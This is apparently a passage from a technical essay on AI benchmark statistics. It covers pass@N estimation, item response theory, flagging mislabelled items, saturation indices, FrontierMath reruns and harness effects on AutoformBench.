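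In a study of other benchmarks, Wang found that a beta distribution with α + β = 1 describes a single model's pass rates well. If that held on KWBench, eight runs of Opus 4.6 would pass about 56% of the tasks at least once, more than the 50.7% that the eight different models cover with one run each. The distribution may not fit KWBench, so the 56% is only an illustration. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found a plain beta distribution too inflexible for pass rates and used a scaled version.

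Researchers who did run systems more than once have found both luck and specialisation. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model web tasks with the page presented in six different ways, such as a screenshot or a text outline. Of 224 tasks from a classified-ads site, 29 were each solved with only one of the six presentations, which looks like specialisation. But when they reran three of the presentations, each run solved 11 to 17 tasks that the other run of the same presentation missed. By comparison, adding the most useful different presentation to the best one gained 16 tasks. Results varied between runs even with a fixed random seed and a sampling temperature of zero.

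Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested directly for luck in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in the random seed, then had each copy answer 240 geometry problems 16 times each. They counted a problem as covered if a copy answered it correctly at least twice. Choosing the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy did. They then shuffled the recorded passes and fails among the copies, separately for each problem, to remove any specialisation, and the gap still averaged 9.6 points.

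They also used half of the answers to each problem to choose the best copy and the other half to score it, which reduced the gap to 2 points. However, the shuffling test can miss small differences. When the researchers simulated a true gap of about 5 points, the test detected the specialisation only half the time.

The same test did find specialisation between two copies that were trained more intensively on different datasets. Their gap was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after shuffling, and none of 2,000 shuffles produced a gap that large. In video generation, *VidRouteBench* (2026) chose the best setup for each prompt using one random seed and scored it using another, and about 47% of the apparent advantage remained.

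The shuffling test requires several answers per model. With only one answer each, shuffling a row that has a single pass gives another row with a single pass, so the solve counts stay the same.

### Concentration in one model

The distribution of lone successes among models can show that the models differ, even when luck could explain their number. In AutoformBench, 66 of the 341 tasks (19%) were each solved by only one model. Luck alone could produce a share as high as 39% among nine identical models, so 19% is unremarkable. But identical models would be equally likely to get each lone success, so the chance that the same model would get all 66 is (1/9)⁶⁵, or about 1 in 10⁶².

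GPT-6 Astra would not get all 66 lone successes by being moderately stronger than the other models either. When exactly one model passes a task, each model's chance of being the one that passed is proportional to its odds of passing, p/(1 − p), where p is its probability of passing. Suppose one model passes half the time and eight others each pass 10% of the time. The first model's odds are 1 and each of the others' are 1/9, so the first would get 9/17 (53%) of the lone successes, or about 35 of 66. GPT-6 Astra would need a share of about 96% to have even a 5% chance of getting all 66. If it passed such tasks half the time, each of the other eight models would have to pass only about 0.6% of the time.

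Concentration is therefore strong evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't establish that Astra would pass each of the 66 tasks again. If Astra passed each of 132 tasks half the time and the other models never passed any of them, one run would also produce about 66 lone successes. In a second run, Astra would pass about 33 of those tasks again and about 33 new ones.

Lone successes that are spread across models, as on KWBench, fit both luck and a group of specialists.

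### The bound after zero successes

The selection effect works in the opposite direction for unsolved items. They count as unsolved because every attempt failed, so their recorded pass rate of zero is probably too low. In the KWBench fit, the expected pass rate on the 110 unsolved tasks is about 4%.

If a model fails an item in every run, the number of runs puts an upper limit on its plausible true pass rate for that item. If the true pass rate is p, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n when n is large. The bound is 95% after one failure, about 9% after 32, and about 2% after 132. The Gemini model in *Bank-World* failed six tasks in all eight attempts, but its true pass rate on any one of them could still be as high as 31%.

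If eight different models each fail once, the 31% bound applies to their average pass rate, so one of them could still have a much higher rate. The bound also assumes independent runs under fixed conditions, so it doesn't apply to runs with a larger budget or a better harness.

No number of failures proves that a model's pass rate is zero, because a low enough positive rate would also make an unbroken series of failures likely. Getting the upper bound on the rate down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs, and a model with a pass rate of 0.01% would still probably fail all of them.

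Solve counts also don't show how many unsolved items are impossible. The beta distribution used above gives every task some chance of success. We can instead assume that 30 of KWBench's 110 unsolved tasks are defective and no model could pass them. The beta-binomial model, refitted to the other 193 tasks, then predicts 37 tasks with one solver, 25 with two and 2 with eight. These predictions are nearly as close to the observed counts as those of the original fit.

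Shared failures can also be more common than such statistical models predict. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), no model solved 17 (5.2%) of the 330 maths problems that all 67 models attempted. A calculation based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Wrong answer keys could cause such an excess, but so could sound problems that are too hard for every model.

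A single success can be more informative than many failures, because one pass proves that the model's success rate is above zero if the verifier is sound. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because it would be very unlikely to succeed by guessing. Wang adds that small benchmarks of hard problems must still meet ordinary statistical standards, and that they probably need to yield more information per question than a pass or a fail.

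## Which items separate models, and when a benchmark is saturated

An item separates two models only if one passes it and the other fails. If k of M models pass an item, it separates each of those k models from each of the M − k that fail, for a total of k(M − k) pairs. With nine models, an item can separate at most 20 of the 36 pairs.

| Models that pass, out of nine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
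|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 0 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 0 |

Unsolved items therefore have no effect on the current ranking, and deleting them would raise every model's percentage by the same factor. But if a tenth model passed one, that item would separate it from all nine earlier models.

An item that only one model solves separates that model from the others but doesn't help rank the others. On AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra is the only model to solve 66 of the tasks. Each of these separates Astra from the eight other models, giving 66 × 8 = 528 pairwise separations across the tasks. The other eight models together solve 216 tasks, but at least 129 of those are solved by all eight, so at most 87 tasks help to rank them.

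The formula does not account for which model in a pair solves the item. In Matrix 1, items 4 and 5 each separate three pairs, although the strongest model solves item 4 and one of the weakest solves item 5. Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones, so item 4 discriminates well and item 5 discriminates badly.

The count also depends on which models are in the comparison. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the top ten systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard. All ten solve 285 of the 500 tasks and none solves 51, so the other 164 tasks separate at least some of them. Across all 134 systems submitted to the leaderboard, only 32 tasks have the same result for every system. Lower-ranked systems must therefore have solved at least 19 of the 51 tasks that the top ten all fail.

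### Item response theory

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, places test-takers and items on one scale. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes the item half the time. The larger a is, the more sharply the pass rate rises around that point. If a is the same for every item, the formula is called the Rasch model.

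Fisher information measures how much one result narrows the estimate of a model's ability. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of a pass-or-fail result. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 50%. The pair count k(M − k) has the same form, since it equals M² × (k/M) × (1 − k/M).

Here are two invented items, both with difficulty 1.

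| Ability θ | Pass rate, a = 2 | Information | Pass rate, a = 1 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 | 12% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 88% | 0.10 |

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items with discrimination a = 2 measure a model of ability 1 with a standard error of 0.1. For a model of ability 3, the standard error is 0.38, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,400 such items. At ability 3, the less discriminating of the two items is more informative.

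In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of item response theory to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They found that the strongest models of the time had abilities above 3, while item difficulties rarely exceeded 1. They then ranked the strong models on all the items and on sets of 1,000 chosen in various ways, and compared these rankings with leaderboards based on human votes. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.24 with all the items, 0.38 with the most discriminating items, and 0.90 with the items that had the most Fisher information.

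SWE-bench shows the same effect. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tasks that don't separate the top ten systems have a higher average discrimination (2.52) than tasks that do (1.82). The first group separates 2023 systems from 2025 systems well, which raises its estimated discrimination, but it doesn't help rank the 2025 leaders.

The theory can also estimate how much room a benchmark has left without counting unsolved items. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive software security, every agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times. A Rasch model places 66 of the tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the strongest agent's ability, which means that agent should solve each of them less than half the time.

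### Items that every model fails

Suppose four models have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all of them fail an item with a discrimination of 1. The chance of four failures is 31% if the item's difficulty is 3, 82% if it is 5, 99% if it is 8, and 99.9% if it is 10. The failures make a low difficulty unlikely, but the fit keeps improving as the difficulty rises, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite.

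A researcher can get a finite estimate of b by restricting its range or by assuming beforehand that extreme difficulties are rare, but the estimate then reflects that restriction or assumption. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, removed items on which every generative model gave the same answer and limited b to between −2 and 2 for the rest. *CWE-bench* keeps tasks that all agents always solved or none ever solved, but marks them with hollow circles in its plot.

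Items that only one model solves cause a similar problem for discrimination. If each model has one attempt and only the strongest passes, the best-fitting curve jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between the top two models, so the estimate of the discrimination parameter *a* is infinite. Discrimination is hard to estimate even with richer data. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, only seven of 84 tasks had a discrimination clearly above the median of 1.96. The highest estimate was 12.97, with an interval from 5.27 to 22.91. Difficulties ranged from −2.2 to 3.1, but all seven of these tasks had difficulties between −0.46 and 0.27.

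Another option is to predict difficulty from the task itself, which gives an estimate even for an unsolved task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts difficulties derived from item response theory. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) presents its predictor as more practical than a method by Ge and colleagues, which needs text embeddings and a rubric score for every task.

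Such predictions can reproduce the faults of the difficulty estimates they are based on. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* warns that an estimated difficulty may also reflect whether the task is feasible, how strict its verifier is, how familiar it is to the models, and noise. A sound task that needs rare skill and an easy task with a broken test can therefore have the same estimated difficulty.

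### Response patterns that suggest a faulty item

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists four common faults in benchmark items: a wrong answer key, incorrect or inconsistent grading, an ambiguous question, and a question that tests something other than the intended skill. Each tends to make an item's results disagree with the rest of the test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for this disagreement by computing statistics for every item from the response matrix and flagging values outside the expected range. An item that weak models pass and strong ones fail is especially suspicious.

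Land and Bikel searched for that pattern in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 models from 2023 to 2026. Every item asks the model to choose the best of several answers. They used a formula with two more parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the pass rate of very weak models, which may be guessing, and d is the pass rate of arbitrarily strong ones. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. After estimating each model's ability, they fitted every item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged the item if 0 fitted better, because that meant stronger models were less likely to match the answer key.

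This flagged 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 assess the arguments that strong models gave for and against each key. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Leaving aside matters of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. In one, two neighbours each eat four apples a day and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The keyed answer is 150, but the correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

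A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well (91.5% instead of 95%). The number of models matters more than the choice of method. With only seven models spread over the same range of ability, the share of mislabelled items in the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%. Many benchmark papers test only about seven models. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) works with six at a time, ordered by performance, and uses its flags only to choose items for closer inspection.

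Sound items can produce the same pattern. The method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Land and Bikel treat these as false alarms. Weaker models apparently guessed and were sometimes right, while stronger models agreed on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel point out that no one can distinguish this from a wrong answer key using response data alone, so someone has to examine the question.

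They also inspected by hand the 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the key. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste. One item asks for a sorting algorithm implemented in Lean, and the answer labelled as better describes the algorithm in a sentence without giving any code.

Unanimous failure is stronger evidence of a faulty item when models could have guessed the answer. Most of these 27 items offer only two answers, so a model that finds the question too hard should still be right about half the time by guessing. If 108 models guessed independently, the chance that all would be wrong is about 3 in 10³³. Their errors are not independent, but unanimous failure on such an item still suggests that the answer key is wrong. Guessing almost never succeeds on a Lean proof or a software task, so we would expect every model to fail a sound task that is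 hard enough. These 27 items therefore don't show that unsolved items are usually faulty.

Zhou and colleagues call the parameter d "feasibility" and interpret low values as a sign of flawed questions, especially in the science benchmarks TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond. But in their rankings, the five benchmarks with the highest average difficulty also have the lowest average feasibility, which suggests that low values may instead reflect hard questions. They tested 12 models, none of them strong by current standards, so a question too hard for all of them is hard to distinguish from one with no correct answer.

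### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks that were between one month and nine and a half years old. It defines a benchmark as saturated if its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

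Their index uses the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and the number of items, n.

1. Estimate the standard error of the gap as √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n).
2. Divide the gap, s₁ − s₅, by this standard error to get R.
3. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the gap is zero and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

On Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the best model scores 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The two variance terms are 0.992 × 0.008 = 0.0079 and 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, which add up to 0.0256. Dividing the sum by √500 = 22.4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.034. R is then 0.01/0.034 = 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.087) = 0.92.

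| Level of saturation | Index | Gap in standard errors (R) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | Up to 0.32 | Math-500 (0.92) |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 | LiveCodeBench (0.77) |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 | TruthfulQA (0.55) |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 | Humanity's Last Exam (0.22) |
| Very low | Below 0.01 | Over 2.15 | – |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. But these counts depend heavily on the first step, which divides by √n where the usual formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate, but this treats the 500 problems of Math-500 as if there were only 22. Using n instead gives Math-500 a standard error of 0.007, an R of 1.40 and an index of 0.14, which moves it from "very high" to "low". Across the 60 benchmarks, the change leaves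 the order much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stay in the same bin. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

The bins also don't match the paper's test for telling models apart. At 95% confidence, that test requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam has a gap of only 1.23 standard errors by the paper's method, yet the paper presents it as a benchmark that still separates models well.

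In a regression on many properties, a benchmark's age and number of items were most consistently associated with saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. The result for size follows partly from how the index is defined, because having more items shrinks the standard error and lowers the index for any given gap. The raw trend with age is modest and not statistically significant. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old.

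Benchmarks with private test questions were no less saturated than public ones, though only four were private. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.

### Different causes behind the same index

The index depends only on two scores and the number of items, not on which items the models fail or why. Suppose the top five models on a 500-item benchmark all score between 78% and 79%. The index is the same whether 100 of the items are defective or none are. If 100 are defective, the models are close to the highest possible score of 80%. If all the items are sound, more than 100 remain for better models to solve.

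The index is also the same if all the models do badly. Subtracting each Math-500 score from 100%, so that the best model scores 1.8% and the fifth 0.8%, leaves the gap and both variance terms unchanged, so the index is again 0.92. Even two models with identical scores may solve entirely different items, and then every item that either solves separates them.

The definition of saturation requires scores near the benchmark's ceiling, which would exclude some of these cases. But Akhtar and colleagues rarely know the true ceiling, so they use the best observed score, which the best model always matches. They acknowledge this problem and describe LiveBench, which has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%, as probably stagnated. They also note that a stagnated benchmark can start to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives.

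In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same index, arguing that tasks such as creative writing have a permanent limit because the right answer depends on the reader's taste. The paper reports that most writing benchmarks have top scores well below the maximum, and that all but one are highly saturated. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit inconsistent judging, or a weakness that current models share and later models may overcome. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the items and the grading.

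### Saturation at the top and across most models

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of saturation. Ceiling saturation begins when the best two or three models score about 95% or more. Discriminative saturation begins when most models score above 90%. The paper argues that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete. It compares a benchmark with only ceiling saturation to a school exam that is still useful even though a few students get everything right.

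Their example compares a set of 500 maths problems with one task from ProofGrid, their benchmark of short formal proofs that a program can check.

| Model | MATH-500 | Proof-writing task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The best score is slightly higher on the proof task, yet the gap between first and last is 59 points instead of 3.9.

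Whether ceiling saturation matters depends on the purpose of the test. The proof task would still be suitable for choosing among cheap models or tracking progress over several years. It would be a poor way to compare models that all score 94% or more, which is often the comparison that companies and regulators care about. SWE-bench similarly separates the full range of 134 systems well, but only a third of its tasks separate any of the top ten.

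### The limits of small, hard sets

Researchers usually respond to saturation by writing harder items, but experts can write and check only a limited number. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, began with 52 standard mechanics problems. Of 13 models, 11 solved at least 45 and four solved all 52. They then wrote 25 harder problems that combine two kinds of physical behaviour, such as a beam that first bends elastically and then deforms permanently. On these, 14 models scored from 0 to 25.

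The harder set separates strong models from weak ones, but it can't rank the best. Seven models solved 22 to 25 of its 25 problems. For a model that solved 23, or 92%, the 95% confidence interval is 75% to 98%. Narrowing that to about three points either way would take roughly 300 problems of similar difficulty.

Comparing models problem by problem doesn't solve this. A model that solves all 25 problems and one that solves 22 differ on three, all in favour of the first. If the two were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance that all three would favour the same one is 25%. That chance drops below 5% only when there are at least six such problems, so a perfect score is clearly better only than a score of 19 or less.

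A small set of problems can also separate models if it tests a different ability. Yang and Wang made 30 problems impossible by changing one value or assumption in each, then counted how often each model refused to give a solution. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven, although GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the 25 sound problems (16, compared with 19).

### Estimating ability from solved items

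An item that every model passes does not separate any two models, but they may have solved it in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these differences show up in transcripts, the full records of how models worked through a task.

The researchers simulated saturation using past models and benchmarks in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they took the three strongest models from the half-year before and set aside as easy the items that all three had solved. They used item response theory to estimate the new models' abilities from the remaining, harder items, then tried to predict those abilities from transcripts of correct solutions to the easy items.

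The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs, with the earlier models as reference points. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's mean squared error was 0.26. The error was 5.3 times as large, at 1.37, for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. This baseline is weak, but scores alone can't give a better estimate if every model passes every item. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, did not clearly beat the baseline.

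The pairwise method clearly beat the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. In tests on earlier periods, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested in maths and science. It did worst in maths in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The method underestimated their abilities by two to three units, and hiding the reasoning from the judge only halved the error.

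Evaluators would most need warning of a much stronger new model when a change of this kind occurs. The researchers here checked the prediction on harder items, but evaluators in that situation would have none. Because the method uses only correct solutions, it recovers information from items that every model passes but not from items that every model fails.

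## What repeated runs of the same model show

Running a model several times on the same items gives a direct estimate of its pass rate on each one, which a response matrix built from single runs can't provide. Researchers usually summarise repeated runs with pass@N.

### Estimating pass@N

The obvious way to measure pass@N is to make N attempts at every item and count the items with at least one pass. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out that this estimate can vary a lot from one set of attempts to the next. They instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the passes, c, and calculate the chance that N attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one pass:

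1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Suppose a model passes an item in 2 of 20 attempts. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 of the 20 attempts, and 8,568 of them contain neither pass, so the estimate of pass@5 for this item is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45%. Averaging these estimates over all items gives the benchmark's pass@5. Treating the observed pass rate of 10% as the true rate would instead give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

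Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 Python problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Such gains depend on a verifier to pick out the successful attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, an improved version of Codex wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers kept only the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability, the figure fell to 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single attempt.

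### GPT-5 over 32 runs of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025). The runs covered the 290 private problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so repeated guessing almost never succeeds.

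| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | – |
| 2 | 101 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 1.5 |

GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Some earlier studies had found that pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N runs, grows by a constant amount with each doubling, which would eventually take it to 100%.

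Epoch AI then drew ten problems at random from those that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. Counting earlier attempts, each of the ten problems had gone unsolved 132 times in a row, so its pass rate is probably below about 2%. The test is less informative about the other unsolved problems. If 100 more attempts were enough to solve a quarter of them, a random sample of ten would still include none of those about 6% of the time.

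It also doesn't show that the model could never solve the ten problems. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 would solve it about once in 1,000 attempts and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

### The 25 problems solved in only one group of runs

Epoch AI also pooled these runs with 95 others it had accumulated. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The study divides the runs into six groups. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 were solved in at least two groups and 25 in only one.

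| Group | Runs | Share of problems solved | Problems solved in no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| Various models on Epoch's public results page | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |

The number of attempts doesn't explain the 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent solved, since GPT-5 had twice as many runs and only one such problem. ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search, and Epoch AI considers this the likely reason. Models can't simply look up the answers to the benchmark's questions, but some questions require adapting obscure results. The search explanation is plausible but untested, because ChatGPT Agent also differed from the others in its model and harness. Running the same model with and without search would test it directly.

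Prior exposure to the problems is another possible explanation. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, has all 290 problems and the solutions to 237 of them. But GPT-5 is also an OpenAI model, so exposure alone would not explain why ChatGPT Agent solved so many more of these problems than GPT-5 did.

The other 11 problems are harder to interpret. The seven from the results page come from a mixture of models, so more than one model may have solved some of them. Gemini's two come from a single run, and a second run might not solve them. The study doesn't report how many of ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved each of its 14 problems, so some of those solves may also have been lucky.

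Epoch AI concludes from the 140 shared problems that models from different developers have similar strengths. The grouping probably exaggerates the similarity a little. The results page already listed a run of GPT-5, and if the 52 runs include it, a problem that only GPT-5 solved could count as solved in two groups.

### The estimated cap of 70%

The study goes on to estimate what share of the problems these models would solve if they had unlimited further runs.

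1. The pooled runs had already solved 57%.
2. GPT-5's gains had been shrinking by about one point per doubling, so one more doubling would add about 0.5 points and later ones nothing. ChatGPT Agent's last gain was 4 points, so its next three would be about 3, 2 and 1. If the two models' new solutions never overlapped, they would add about 7 points, for a total of 64%.
3. The remaining models had solved 13 problems that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had. If they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent, they would add another 6 points, for a total of 70%.

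The estimate allows for 10% of the problems to be faulty, which leaves about 20% that are sound but that models probably can't solve. Epoch AI calls the estimate guesswork, and some of the assumptions behind it are cautious. New solutions from different models would overlap, which would lower the total number of problems solved.

The weakest assumption is that the gains keep shrinking by one point per doubling until they reach zero. ChatGPT Agent's gains were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points, which also fit a decline of about 17% per doubling. If the gains kept shrinking by 17%, the remaining ones would add up to 4.0 × 0.83/0.17, or about 20 points instead of 6. With 20 points for ChatGPT Agent and 20 for the remaining models, the cap would be about 97%.

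Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that n runs per problem determine pass@N only for N up to n, except in special cases. Predictions for larger N depend on an assumption about how many problems have very low pass rates, and adding more problems to the benchmark doesn't remove the need for that assumption. Using public data with 10,000 runs per problem, they calculated what 16 runs per problem would have revealed. For one model on a set of maths problems, the share left unsolved after 1,000 runs could have differed by a factor of more than 2,600 without contradicting the 16-run results.

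The data support GPT-5's estimated cap of 50% well for a doubling from 32 to 64 runs, but not for unlimited runs. As a model makes more attempts, the problems left are increasingly those with low pass rates, so each further set of 16 runs solves a smaller fraction of them on average. From 16 to 32 runs, the number of problems GPT-5 had not solved fell from 160 to 156, or by 2.5%. Another 32 runs should therefore leave at least 156 × 0.975² ≈ 148 unsolved, which puts pass@64 at no more than about 49%. For 1,000 runs, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 88%.

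Slow gains don't imply a cap on the share of problems solved either. If pass rates follow a beta distribution, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* points out that halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or about ten times as many if α is 0.3. Only problems with a pass rate of exactly zero create a cap.

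The 70% figure described the models of October 2025, but Epoch AI also projected that a single model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. It argued that the pooled result made this plausible, since models had already solved nearly that many problems at least once. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50%. Epoch AI suggested that when a model reached 70%, researchers should check how much of the gain came from problems that had been solved before, which would indicate better reliability, and how much came from problems that had not, which would indicate greater capability.

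### Stable reruns on AutoformBench

AutoformBench's solve counts come from one run per model. To test how repeatable such results are, Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three more times on 72 of the 341 Lean tasks. The sample kept the original proportions of tasks solved by both models, by one, or by neither.

| Model | Solved in each run | Solved in at least one run | Same result in all three |
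|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43, 44, 43 | 45 | 69 of 72 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38, 36, 38 | 39 | 69 of 72 |

When a model solved a task in all three runs, it usually used the same mathematical argument each time (38 of 42 tasks for Sol and 34 of 36 for Gemini).

Other benchmarks are much less stable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Over five runs, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would vary on 37% of the tasks. A stronger agent, which averaged 63.5%, would have varying results on 27%. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had chosen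 this model because its results were likely to vary.

AutoformBench's results may be stable partly because feedback from Lean lets a model make many attempts within one run, often over more than 100 turns. But agents on SWE-bench can also run code and revise their work, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

The reruns also don't cover the most important cases. GPT-6 Astra solved 66 tasks that no other model solved, but Arnal and colleagues didn't rerun Astra. They did retest 28 tasks that both Sol and Gemini had failed, and Sol must have solved at least one of them. Sol had originally solved 43 of the 72 tasks, and its three new runs together solved 45, including at least two it had failed before. Gemini had solved only one of Sol's earlier failures, so at least one of Sol's new successes was among the 28.

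### One model in two harnesses

Arnal and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 on all 341 tasks both in the simple harness they used for every model and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Opus 5 solved 198 tasks in both harnesses and 110 in neither. It solved 20 only in Claude Code and 13 only in the simple harness.

If the two harnesses were equally good, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 13 would be 30% (McNemar's exact test), so the result is no evidence that Claude Code is better on average. This chance would drop below 5% only if the split were at least 23 to 10.

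The test can't show that the harness has no effect, because gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others. One way to check is to compare how many results change when the harness changes with how many change in an ordinary rerun. Arnal and colleagues don't report an unchanged rerun of Opus 5, but they ran it in the same harness with and without the textbook. Eight of 341 results differed (2.3%). Between two reruns of Sol or Gemini, an average of two in 72 results differed (2.8%). Changing the harness altered 33 of 341 results (9.7%), which suggests that the harness affects some individual tasks.

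Opus 5 solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code. In 18 of them, it used the same mathematical approach in the common harness but stopped with one or two proofs unfinished. For Bézout's theorem, a result about how many points two curves share, it wrote 442 lines in the common harness and left the central part incomplete, but wrote 1,740 lines in Claude Code and finished. The extra successes therefore seem to reflect persistence more than a new mathematical ability. The median cost on these 20 tasks was lower in Claude Code, at $56 compared with $120 in the common harness.

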